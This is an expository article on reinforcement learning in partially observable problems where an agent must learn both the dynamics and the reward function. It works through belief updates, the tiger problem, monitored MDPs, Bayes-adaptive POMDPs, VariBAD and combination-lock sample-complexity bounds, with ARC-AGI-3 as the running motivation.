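# Learning the reward function as well as the dynamics in partially observable decision problems

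## The problem: unknown rules, an unknown goal and a partly hidden state

Theories of decision-making describe an agent (a person, a robot or a program) that acts in an environment step by step and tries to do well by some measure. Most of them assume that the agent sees the whole situation, knows how its actions change things, or at least knows what it is trying to achieve. In a harder class of problems, the agent sees only part of the state of its environment and doesn't know the rules by which that state changes or what counts as success. It has to learn the rules and the goal by acting.

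A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games used as a benchmark, or standard test, for AI systems. Its technical report, ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The screen gives no instructions, and the designers kept out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The player takes one action per turn, and nothing moves between turns. Each game accepts some subset of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on one cell of the grid. A level ends when the player meets an unstated condition. A language model playing the game gets a prompt of a few lines, in which the only stated purpose is "Your goal is to win."

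A player starts with some information about the keys. ARC Prize's developer documentation page *Actions* loosely maps the first four to up, down, left and right, but the effect of each varies from game to game. A program that plays also gets a list of the actions the current game accepts. If the list includes clicking, it does not show which cells respond.

A sample game, whose code ARC Prize publishes for people who want to build their own games, shows how much the player has to guess. The program scatters coloured blocks over the grid, clicking a block removes it, and the level ends when no blocks remain. The first level has one block, so clicking it wins. The player might then infer that the aim is to clear the board or to hit a block of that colour, or only that clicking on things is good. The next level has four blocks, and removing one does not end the level, which rules out the idea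 that clicking any block wins. Goal hypotheses are guesses like these, precise enough for play to contradict.

### Planning with a known model

The usual mathematical description starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a paper that connected work in operations research with artificial intelligence, define it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$:

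- $S$ is a finite set of states of the world.
- $A$ is a finite set of actions.
- $T$ is the transition function, also called the dynamics. $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R$ is the reward function. $R(s, a)$ is the immediate reward that the agent can expect for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is called the Markov property. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, though it may be quite unsure what its next action will do.

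A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that last assumption. The tuple becomes $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$, where $\Omega$ is a set of observations and $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has taken it to state $s'$. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot might be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. ARC-AGI-3 games can also hide part of their state. The Foundation's testing software maps each game as a network of states and identifies each state by the frame on the screen together with the hidden state.

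The remedy is memory, in a particular form. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every state, and revises it after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

To update its belief, the agent considers each state $s'$ it could now be in. It sums the probabilities of reaching $s'$ from every possible previous state, weighting each by its belief that it was in that previous state. It multiplies this sum by the probability of its latest observation if it is now in $s'$. It then divides the results for all states by their total so that they sum to 1. The new belief contains all the information from past actions and observations that is relevant to the current state, so the agent doesn't need to remember them.

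A corridor of four cells shows how an agent updates its belief about where it is. The third cell is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look the same. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of those three cells. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. A move into the wall at either end leaves it in place. After the first move, the agent does not see the goal, so its belief is now 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief for the fourth cell is 0.736.

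The agent must know both $T$ and $O$ to do this calculation. Without the figure of 0.9, it could not get from the first belief to the second. The reward does not appear in the update. The agent uses it afterwards to work out what an action is worth, by averaging over its belief: $\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Their defence is that the belief comes from a correct model and so matches the true probabilities. The defence is sound, but it depends entirely on the model being correct. An agent with wrong dynamics or a wrong reward function could calculate that it is doing very well when it is actually doing badly.

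The best-known example is the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly indicates which door the tiger is behind with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

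If the agent has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door is worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ on average and listening is worth $-1$, so it listens. With a single action left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the other one, because at 90 per cent the expected payoff is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, the same as for listening. One growl from the left raises its belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.85, which is too low, and a second raises it to about 0.97, which is enough. Over a long run with discounting, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, and then to open the opposite door. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the required margin rises from two to five.

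This agent never experiments. Before its first move it knows that there are two states, that listening doesn't move the tiger, how often it will mishear and what the penalty for a mistake is. The only thing it doesn't know is where the tiger is, and it can compute in advance how strongly each growl should count as evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues call this planning, in which the agent starts from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and a reward structure, and looks for the best way to behave.

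Without the model, the same two doors pose a different problem. The agent doesn't know what a growl means, including whether it marks the door to open or the door to avoid, and it doesn't know whether listening moves the tiger. It also can't work out that opening a door might bring a penalty of 100, and the direct way to learn this is to open one.

### Dual discovery

*Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026), a paper about a language-model agent for ARC-AGI-3, models the games as a POMDP. The states are the hidden states of the game, the observations are the frames on the screen, and the agent knows neither the transition function $T$ nor the reward function $R$. The agent must learn an approximate model of both from its interactions and use that model to choose actions that maximise the game score. Arjmandi calls this a dual-discovery requirement and argues that it sets ARC-AGI-3 apart from standard POMDP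 settings, where the agent either knows the dynamics or can learn them from a fixed distribution. That may overstate the difference, since Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as typically starting with both functions unknown.

The unknown rules and the unknown goal each make the other harder to learn. A player who cannot yet move a piece reliably cannot reach the state that would reveal the goal, and without knowing the goal, the player cannot tell which mechanics are worth testing. Every test also counts against the player, because the benchmark's score compares the total number of actions, including exploration, with a human baseline.

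Arjmandi's tuple labels only $T$ and $R$ as unknown, but a newcomer to one of these games does not know $S$ either. The agent in the tiger problem knew that the world had two states, whereas the newcomer has to invent a state space from the frames it sees, and may do so badly. There are $16^{4096}$ possible frames, and the newcomer has to work out for itself that some cells make up a piece it can move, that others are walls, and that a strip along the edge may be a display.

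The tuple also leaves out the agent's prior, which is what it assumes before it acts. The agent needs a prior because any finite record of play fits infinitely many rules and goals. The ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides and outsides, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects act with a purpose. This knowledge narrows the plausible rules considerably but the plausible goals less, since "clear the board" and "remove the red block" are equally consistent with it.

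The most important omission for learning $R$ is that Arjmandi's formal statement does not specify how the agent finds out whether it has earned a reward, because the observations in the tuple are only frames.

### Not knowing the reward function and not seeing the reward

An agent may not know the reward function, which specifies how much reward each state and action yields. It may also be unable to observe the reward it receives after acting. These two conditions are easily confused, but either can hold without the other.

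The agent in the tiger problem knows the reward function, so it can compute each action's expected reward and would act just as well without ever seeing a payoff. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn from the rewards it sees. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) sets this up as an MDP in which the agent knows neither the transition function nor the reward function $R$, but receives a numerical reward after every action. Each reward is a sample of $R$ at one state and action, and with enough samples the agent can estimate the function.

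Parisi and colleagues then study what happens when the agent sometimes can't see its reward. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor with a small coin at the left end, close to where it starts, and a large coin at the right end. Pressing a button reduces the agent's reward but lets it see a coin's value. If the agent picks up a coin without having pressed the button, it still earns the coin's value but sees a blank in place of a number. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can't discover this without pressing it first.

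Optimistic exploration, a common method, fails in this corridor. An optimistic agent assumes the best about anything it has not tried and lowers its estimates when the rewards disappoint. Here it walks to the nearer coin and gets a blank instead of a number, so it learns nothing about what that place is worth. Its estimate stays high, and it goes on preferring the nearer coin.

The general model behind this example is the monitored MDP, in which a second process, the monitor, controls when the agent sees its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) contrasts this model, which may hide the reward, with the older POMDP, which hides the state. Arjmandi's description of dual discovery includes a hidden state and an unknown reward function but doesn't specify whether the agent sees the reward, so problems that fit it can differ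 enormously in difficulty. It helps to distinguish three cases: the agent sees a reward at every step, a signal only when it succeeds, or no signal at all.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's test problem is an example of a reward at every step, as long as the monitoring stays on. A robot looks after eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns 1 for watering a plant that is at all dry, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. If a person or a moisture sensor reports each result, the robot learns of a mistake immediately. It hardly needs a hypothesis about its goal, because it can learn the value of each action case by case.

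ARC-AGI-3 is a case where the success signal appears only on success. ARC Prize's *Execute simple action 1*, the reference page for one of the keys, lists what a program gets back after pressing it: one or more frames, a status (in progress, won or lost), the number of levels completed, the number needed to win, and the actions available next. The count of completed levels ranges from 0 to 254 and changes only when a level ends. Arjmandi describes the feedback as a score in the same range that arrives after every action, but it isn't a running reward. The last level of the sample game has 64 blocks, and a player who has removed 63 of them gets the same count and status as one who has removed none.

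The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game can recognise success when it comes, but doesn't know which of the states it could reach would produce it. Such a reward is called sparse, and Parisi and colleagues rightly insist that a sparse reward is not the same as an unseen one. From an unchanged count, the player can rule out the state it has just reached, but can't tell whether that state was close to success. Success can take a long time to find. The Foundation's limit for accepting a level was one success in 10,000 attempts by a player acting at random, though opening levels, which serve as tutorials, can be easier. For the first level of a game called ls20, the chance is 1 in 355.

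Some of these games can also end in defeat, which changes the status to "game over", so feedback does not come only on success. From a defeat, the player learns about states to avoid and can rule out some candidate goals, but cannot identify the actual goal.

Some problems fall between those that give the agent a success signal and those that give it no reward information. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) mentions one established line of work on such problems, active reinforcement learning, in which the agent can always see the reward if it accepts a penalty. The paper itself also allows for rewards that the agent can never observe.

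Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a monitored MDP solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that fits the agent's evidence. If there is no such policy, the problem is unsolvable, and the agent can never know whether its policy is the best one. They call a problem hopeless in the extreme case, where every policy is optimal under some reward function that fits the evidence. Their example is a problem in which the agent never observes a reward. Such an agent may learn the dynamics perfectly, but no amount of experience will give it a reason to prefer one policy to another.

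## Is an unknown reward function a new kind of problem?

Arjmandi argues that dual discovery differs from standard POMDPs, which is true if "standard" means planning, the subject of most POMDP research. Reinforcement learning, however, routinely allows for an agent that knows neither the reward function nor the dynamics. A Bayesian tradition dating back to about 1960 treats both unknowns as part of the hidden state, which makes dual discovery an ordinary but very large POMDP.

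### Planning and reinforcement learning

According to *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), most POMDP research studies planning with a fully specified model, as in the tiger problem. An ARC-AGI-3 player isn't given such a model.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is usually defined as Murphy describes it, with both the dynamics and the reward function unknown at the start. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) define it the same way in *VARIBAD*, and *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) defines it slightly more loosely, with one or both unknown. The field also includes problems with a hidden state. In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) note that researchers conventionally model the environment as an MDP or, where the agent can't always see the state, as a POMDP. By these definitions, dual discovery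 is reinforcement learning in a POMDP.

The Chain problem, one of the survey's running examples, has five states and two actions. The first action moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2, and the second action swaps these probabilities. Each return to the start gives a reward of 2, while the far end of the chain gives 10, so the best policy is always to take the first action. If the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards, this textbook exercise has the two unknowns of dual discovery. The agent has to learn both, and it may settle on collecting rewards of 2 before it ever receives a 10.

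This problem is still much easier than an ARC-AGI-3 game, because the agent sees a reward at every step. Model-free methods such as Q-learning use these rewards to estimate how good each action is, without building a model of the environment. An agent trained this way can play well without an explicit representation of the goal. These methods are much less useful to a player who sees no sign of success until a level ends.

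### Unknown rules as part of the state

The Bayesian approach treats a parameter the agent doesn't know as a part of the state it can't see. The tiger's position and the accuracy of the agent's hearing are both hidden facts about the world, and the agent can hold a belief about either. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the idea to work on "dual control" in the early 1960s, which aimed to represent uncertainty about the model's parameters explicitly. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more recent name for such a problem, the epistemic POMDP. Even an agent that sees the whole screen faces partial observability in this sense, because it can't tell which of many possible environments it is in.

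In the simplest version of the problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent sees the state and knows the state set $S$, the action set $A$ and the reward function $R$, but not the transition function $T$. *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), a doctoral thesis, developed ways to compute policies for this model. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) derives the model step by step.

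For each state $s$ and action $a$, the agent is missing a list of probabilities, one for each possible next state. It keeps a count $\phi^a_{ss'}$ for every transition from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$. The counts for one state and action define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_k)$:

$$f(p \mid \phi) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i^{\phi_i - 1}$$

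This choice makes learning very easy. When the agent observes a transition, Bayes' rule reduces to adding 1 to the matching count. Ross and colleagues write this update as $U(\phi, s, a, s')$. The probability that the agent should expect for a transition is that transition's share of the total:

$$T_\phi(s, a, s') = \frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''} \phi^a_{ss''}}$$

The starting counts are the prior. Their ratio sets what the agent expects, and their total sets how strongly it holds that expectation. Counts of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give the first outcome a probability of one half, but observing that outcome once raises the first estimate to 0.67 and the second only to 0.505.

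*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A cancer patient in remission goes without treatment, and at the next visit may still be in remission, have a slow relapse or have an aggressive one. The counts for these three outcomes are (5, 1, 0). The patient has a slow relapse, so the counts become (5, 2, 0), and the estimated probability of a slow relapse rises from 1/6 to 2/7. The zero gives an aggressive relapse no probability, so a policy computed from these counts would not account for one. A careful modeller would therefore start the count for every possible outcome above zero.

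The next step is to add the counts to the state. Ross and colleagues call the pair $(s, \phi)$ a hyper-state. The agent can calculate the probability that action $a$ leads to $(s', \phi')$, which is $T_\phi(s, a, s')$ if $\phi' = U(\phi, s, a, s')$ and zero otherwise. The reward is still $R(s, a)$. Although the agent began without a known model, the result is an MDP with a fully known one, because the next hyper-state depends only on the current one and the action.

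In any MDP, the best achievable value of a state satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines it through the values of the states that can follow:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the hyper-state takes the place of the state, and the expected probabilities take the place of the true ones:

$$V^*(s, \phi) = \max_a \Big[ R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_\phi(s, a, s')\, V^*\big(s', U(\phi, s, a, s')\big) \Big]$$

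The important change is in the last term, where an action now leads to new counts as well as a new state. Better-informed counts can be worth more because they allow better choices later. The equation therefore already includes the value of information, and the agent needs no separate rule for when to experiment. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting behaviour as exploring when the expected benefit of resolving an uncertainty exceeds the action's expected cost. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a driver on an unfamiliar racetrack brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery it is. The braking slows the first run, so at that stage the driver does worse than one who already knows the track.

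The drawback is the size of the new problem. If any of five states can follow any other, ten steps can produce up to $5^{10}$ sequences of states, nearly ten million. Duff's thesis therefore relies on simulation and approximation. The model also keeps separate counts for every state and action, so the agent can't apply what it learns in one state to any other. A player who finds that a key moves a piece upwards would have to learn this again in every new position. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues mention a remedy, parameter tying, in which several states share the same counts, but somebody has to decide which states should share them.

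### When the state is hidden too

*Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) extended the model to hidden states. This is harder because an agent that can't see the state doesn't know which count to increase. If it might have been in either of two states before it acted, its action might have produced any of several transitions.

The solution is to treat the correct counts as hidden too. The agent keeps a second set of counts, $\psi^a_{s'o}$, of how often it has observed $o$ after action $a$ led to state $s'$. These counts give expected observation probabilities $O_\psi(s', a, o)$, just as $\phi$ gives expected transition probabilities. A hyper-state is now $(s, \phi, \psi)$, and the agent holds a belief over hyper-states.

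After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, it takes every hyper-state that it considers possible and every next state $s'$. For each combination it increases the counts that would be right if that transition had happened. It then gives the resulting hyper-state the weight

$$b(s, \phi, \psi)\; T_\phi(s, a, s')\; O_\psi(s', a, o)$$

The update adds the weights of any hyper-states that coincide and divides each sum by the total weight, as in the ordinary belief update. The belief therefore covers many possible histories, each with a record of what the agent would have learned if that history were true.

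The Bellman equation is the usual one for a POMDP, with $\tau(b, a, o)$ for the updated belief:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_{s, \phi, \psi} b(s, \phi, \psi)\, R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V^*\big(\tau(b, a, o)\big) \Big]$$

Ross and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps the belief covers at most $|S|^{t+1}$ hyper-states. With two states, the bound is 2,048 after ten steps and about two million after twenty. They also prove that the agent can stop counting with little loss once the counts are large enough, because adding 1 to a large count hardly changes the probabilities. This makes the problem finite, though usually still far too large to solve exactly.

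### Adding an unknown reward function

Neither model so far has an unknown reward function, which gives Arjmandi's contrast some support. In most of this literature the agent knows $R$. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* gives the usual reason, which is that the designer chooses the reward function. In their survey, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues add that researchers have found unknown dynamics more interesting because dynamics are often hard to specify in advance. Ross and colleagues assume a known $R$ only "for brevity of presentation" and say that the framework extends easily to an unknown one. The survey cites five papers, the earliest from 1999, that treat the reward as uncertain. Assuming a known reward function is therefore a convention that the mathematics doesn't require.

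To drop the convention, let a parameter $\theta$ pick out one reward function $R_\theta$ from a set of candidates, and add it to the hyper-state. Unlike the physical state, $\theta$ never changes during play. The expected immediate reward becomes an average over everything the agent is unsure of:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_{s, \phi, \psi, \theta} b(s, \phi, \psi, \theta)\, R_\theta(s, a)$$

If the agent sees a reward $r$ after acting, the update gains one factor, the probability of that reward under each candidate:

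$$b(s, \phi, \psi, \theta)\; \Pr(r \mid s, a, \theta)\; T_\phi(s, a, s')\; O_\psi(s', a, o)$$

Dual discovery can now be stated formally and completely in a model whose main parts date from 2007. The new factor is also consistent with the previous section's results on unseen rewards in monitored MDPs. If the agent never sees $r$, the factor drops out, and nothing else in the product depends on $\theta$. However much the agent learns about the dynamics, its belief about $\theta$ then does not change unless the prior links $\theta$ to something the agent can see, such as the layout of the screen or the behaviour of a person who knows the goal.

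Ross and colleagues point out that several sets of dynamics parameters may explain the data equally well. The agent then can't tell which set is true, but any of them will do for predicting future observations. When the reward is unseen, fitting the data isn't enough, because reward functions that fit equally well can lead to opposite actions.

Someone also has to choose the form of $\theta$. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the simplest choice in the survey is a separate success probability for each state and action, with a Beta distribution over it (a Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes). This would work poorly in an ARC-AGI-3 game because, if every state has its own independent chance of being the winning one, a player who fails in one state learns nothing about the others, and a player who wins the first level learns nothing about the second. A goal hypothesis such as "no blocks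 remain" is a value of $\theta$ that covers many states at once, so a player can carry it from level to level.

### Two doors and an unknown prize

A small made-up example shows how much an unknown reward function lowers the expected return under different kinds of feedback. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure, placed at random at the start of each episode. Listening gives a reward of −0.2 and indicates the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Opening a door ends the episode and gives a reward of +1 or −1. The parameter $\theta$ determines which of the two contents gives +1. Both values of $\theta$ are equally likely at the outset, and $\theta$ stays the same across episodes. There are two episodes and no discounting. The table gives the expected return of the best policy in each case.

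| What the agent knows or sees | First episode | Second episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows θ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Doesn't know θ, sees the contents and the payment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't know θ, sees the payment but not the contents | −0.2 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Doesn't know θ, never sees the payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that knows $\theta$ listens once and opens the door that the signal favours. Its expected payment is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$, or 0.5 after the cost of listening. Listening a second time isn't worth it. The two signals agree with probability 0.745, and otherwise they cancel out, leaving even odds. If the agent opens a door in either case, its expected payment is still 0.7. The only gain is the chance to start again after a disagreement, which is worth $0.255 \times 0.5 \approx 0.13$, less than the 0.2 that the second signal costs.

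Now suppose that the agent doesn't know $\theta$ but sees both what is behind the door it opens and the reward it receives. In the first episode, its expected reward is zero whichever door it opens, even if it knows where the tiger is, because it doesn't know whether the tiger or the treasure gives the positive reward. So it opens a door at once. If it finds the tiger and loses 1, for example, it learns that the treasure gives the positive reward. Opening one door is enough to learn $\theta$, so the second episode is worth the full 0.5.

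If the agent never sees a payment, its belief about $\theta$ stays at one half. Listening is then useless, and every door is worth zero on average, so the whole problem is worth zero too. More episodes would not help. Over a hundred episodes, an agent that knew $\theta$ would earn 50 on average, and one that saw contents and payments would earn 49.5, but this agent would still earn zero.

The case where the agent sees the reward but not the contents is the hardest to work out. If it opens a door without listening, a reward of +1 could mean that it found the treasure and the treasure gives +1, or that it found the tiger and the tiger gives +1. The two are equally likely, so it learns nothing about $\theta$. Suppose instead that it listens first, hears a signal that the tiger is on the left, opens the right-hand door and receives +1. The probability of this reward was 0.85 if the treasure gives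 +1 and 0.15 if the tiger does, so its belief that the treasure gives +1 is now 0.85.

In the second episode the agent listens again and opens the door that seems to hide the treasure. It gets +1 if it is right about both $\theta$ and the location, or wrong about both, which has probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. The expected payment is $0.745 - 0.255 = 0.49$, or 0.29 after the cost of listening. Subtracting the 0.2 cost of listening in the first episode leaves 0.09. Extra listening in either episode would lower the total. The first signal can't improve the first payment, whose expected value is zero whatever the agent hears. It is worthwhile only because it helps the agent interpret that payment, and so learn about $\theta$.

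Next, suppose the accuracy of listening is also unknown, with a Beta(17, 3) prior. This prior is equivalent to starting with counts of 17 correct signals and 3 wrong ones, so the expected accuracy is again $17/20 = 0.85$. If the agent listens and then sees behind the door that the signal was correct, the counts become (18, 3), and the expected accuracy rises to $18/21 \approx 0.857$. If the signal was wrong, the counts become (17, 4), and the expected accuracy falls to $17/21 \approx 0.810$.

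When the agent can see the contents, it is not worth listening in the first episode just to test the signal. The second episode would be worth 0.514 after a correct signal and 0.419 after a wrong one. Weighted by 0.85 and 0.15, these average exactly 0.5, the same as without a test. In either case, the agent would listen once in the second episode and follow the signal, so it would lose 0.2 on a test that didn't change its actions. As Zintgraf and colleagues put it, the best policy reduces uncertainty only insofar as this raises the expected return.

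When the contents stay hidden, the agent can't confirm any signal, and its belief splits as the Bayes-adaptive POMDP requires. After the same signal and the same +1, it gives probability 0.85 to "the treasure pays, the signal was right, the counts are (18, 3)" and 0.15 to "the tiger pays, the signal was wrong, the counts are (17, 4)". The signal's expected accuracy is still 0.85, but the agent's beliefs about the goal and about the accuracy of its hearing are now linked. This is why *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* defines the belief jointly over the parameters of the dynamics and the reward.

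With this link, listening once in each episode succeeds in the second with probability $0.85 \times 18/21 + 0.15 \times 4/21 \approx 0.757$, which raises the plan's total value from 0.09 to about 0.114. Knowing less helps here because two wrong signals cancel each other out, and if the first was wrong, the second is now more likely to be wrong too.

### Where the prior comes from

Every figure in the example depends on the prior given with the problem, which sets even odds on $\theta$ and odds of 17 to 3 on the signal. Duff's definition of optimal learning also depends on a prior, since it refers to a distribution of environments the agent is likely to encounter. For a real problem, someone has to supply that distribution.

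Ross and colleagues suggest some sources for the prior, such as a manufacturer's statement of a sensor's accuracy or a hospital's data from earlier treatments. Without any such knowledge, a modeller can use a uniform prior, but what it implies depends on how the modeller describes the unknowns. This problem is severe for goals, because equal weight on every cell of a grid is a different prior from equal weight on every colour, or on every short English sentence that describes a winning condition. The choice hardly matters with plenty of data, but it matters when a player has seen only one or two wins.

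VariBAD, the method that Zintgraf and colleagues propose, learns the prior from other tasks. It assumes that designers can draw training tasks from a distribution $p(M)$ of MDPs whose reward and transition functions differ but share some structure. It doesn't keep a count for every transition. It describes each task by a short list of numbers, $m$, which the system has to infer from experience. Three neural networks do the work:

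- The encoder reads the states, actions and rewards so far, written $\tau_{:t}$, and produces a belief $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$ about which task this is.
- The decoder takes a value of $m$ and predicts states and rewards, including those of steps still to come.
- The policy chooses an action from the current state and the encoder's belief.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, p(m)\big)$$

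where $\tau_{:H^+}$ is the whole record up to the final step. The first term rewards beliefs from which the decoder can predict that record, so the encoder has to pick up whatever in the early steps gives away what will happen later. The second term, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, penalises a belief for moving away from the previous one without good reason. Reinforcement learning trains the policy over the same range of tasks. On a new task the decoder plays no part and the weights stay fixed. All the adaptation happens in the belief, and the agent needs no planning, because the policy has already learned what to do with each belief.

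Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the goal is somewhere in a marked area. The ideal explorer sweeps the area without revisiting cells. Posterior sampling, a common shortcut, picks one possible goal at random and walks straight to it. If the guess is wrong, it picks another, so it revisits many cells. Over repeated episodes of 15 steps, the ideal explorer takes until the second episode to perform as well as an agent that already knows the goal. VariBAD takes until the third, and posterior sampling until the sixth.

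VariBAD's agent doesn't know the reward function of the task in front of it. But it has learned from training that the goal is a cell in the marked area and what reward to expect on arrival, so it only has to find out which cell. Without a training distribution, it would have none of this knowledge. The encoder's starting belief is a standard normal distribution over $m$, which means nothing until training has linked values of $m$ to kinds of task. If a new task lies outside the training range, the agent may still become confident, but only about which familiar task the new one most resembles.

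### What the older models leave open

So an unknown reward function doesn't formally make a new kind of problem. The other half of Arjmandi's claim, that the player has no fixed distribution to learn the dynamics from, is stronger. Bayes-adaptive models take a prior as given, and VariBAD needs a supply of related tasks to learn one from. A newcomer to an ARC-AGI-3 game has neither in explicit form. People and language models bring expectations from elsewhere, but nobody has written these down as a probability distribution, so nobody can check whether they give the true rules and goal more than a negligible probability.

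It also matters that the player faces one environment. The best policy for a Bayes-adaptive model is best on average over the prior, and it may do badly in a particular environment that the prior considered unlikely. A designer who will run an agent on thousands of tasks can accept some failures of that sort. For the player of a single unfamiliar game the average is little comfort, and the usual way to correct a bad prior, by collecting more data, uses up actions that count against the score. (Theorems on reinforcement learning put bounds on how much data an agent may need.)

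When a game signals only success, the player also gets much less evidence about the reward function than about the dynamics. Suppose one of 1,000 positions wins, and each is equally likely to be the winning one. If a key press takes the player to a position that doesn't win, the probability of each of the others rises only from 1/1,000 to 1/999. But the player also sees a complete before-and-after picture of what the key does.

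## What theorems say about the cost of learning both

Theorems about reinforcement learning usually measure experience in episodes, which are runs of $H$ steps after which the environment starts again. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of episodes an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. For POMDPs with unknown dynamics, this number can grow exponentially with $H$. The growth comes from problems in which an agent learns almost nothing from a failed attempt, and many later theorems describe kinds of feedback that rule such problems out.

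### The combination lock

A hypothetical lock has six buttons and opens after one particular sequence of ten presses, out of $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ possible sequences. Nothing visible happens until the tenth press, when the lock either opens or resets, so each failed attempt rules out only one sequence. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 30 million attempts on average. If a light went out at the first wrong press, each failure would instead rule out one button at one position. Each of the ten positions has five wrong buttons, so the agent would fail at most 50 times before opening the lock, and 25 times on average.

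Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, turn the lock into a POMDP with only $2H$ states, a good one and a bad one for each step. The right action leads from one good state to the next, and any other action leads to a bad state, from which the agent can't return to a good one. The agent can't tell good states from bad ones from its observations. All the reward comes at the end, and its expected value is $1/2 + \epsilon$ after the right sequence and $1/2$ after any other, so the agent has to repeat a sequence on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ times to notice a difference. With $K$ actions, every algorithm has some lock on which it fails at least a third of the time unless it gets more than about $K^H/\epsilon^2$ episodes. For six actions, ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about six billion episodes, ignoring a constant factor.

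The agent in this proof sees its reward but doesn't know the reward function in advance. Knowing it wouldn't make the problem easy. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, describe a lock that always gives a reward of 1 when it opens, and the agent knows this from the start. The number of samples needed is still exponential in $H$, because knowing the reward doesn't help the agent find out how to open the lock.

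The same lock can also be described as a problem with an unknown goal. Let the state be the list of buttons pressed so far. The agent now sees the whole state and knows the dynamics, since each press adds one item to the list. The only unknown is which of the 60,466,176 full lists earns the reward, and finding it takes exactly as many attempts as before. So the lock is no evidence that unknown dynamics are harder to learn than an unknown goal, or the reverse. Either can take an impractical number of attempts to learn when failures are uninformative.

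Letting the learner start partway through doesn't necessarily help. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) analyses a variant of the lock in which the learner can restart at a later step, in one of four hidden states picked at random. The observations are so rich that working out which state each one belongs to is itself an enormous learning problem, and the learner still can't find the best policy efficiently.

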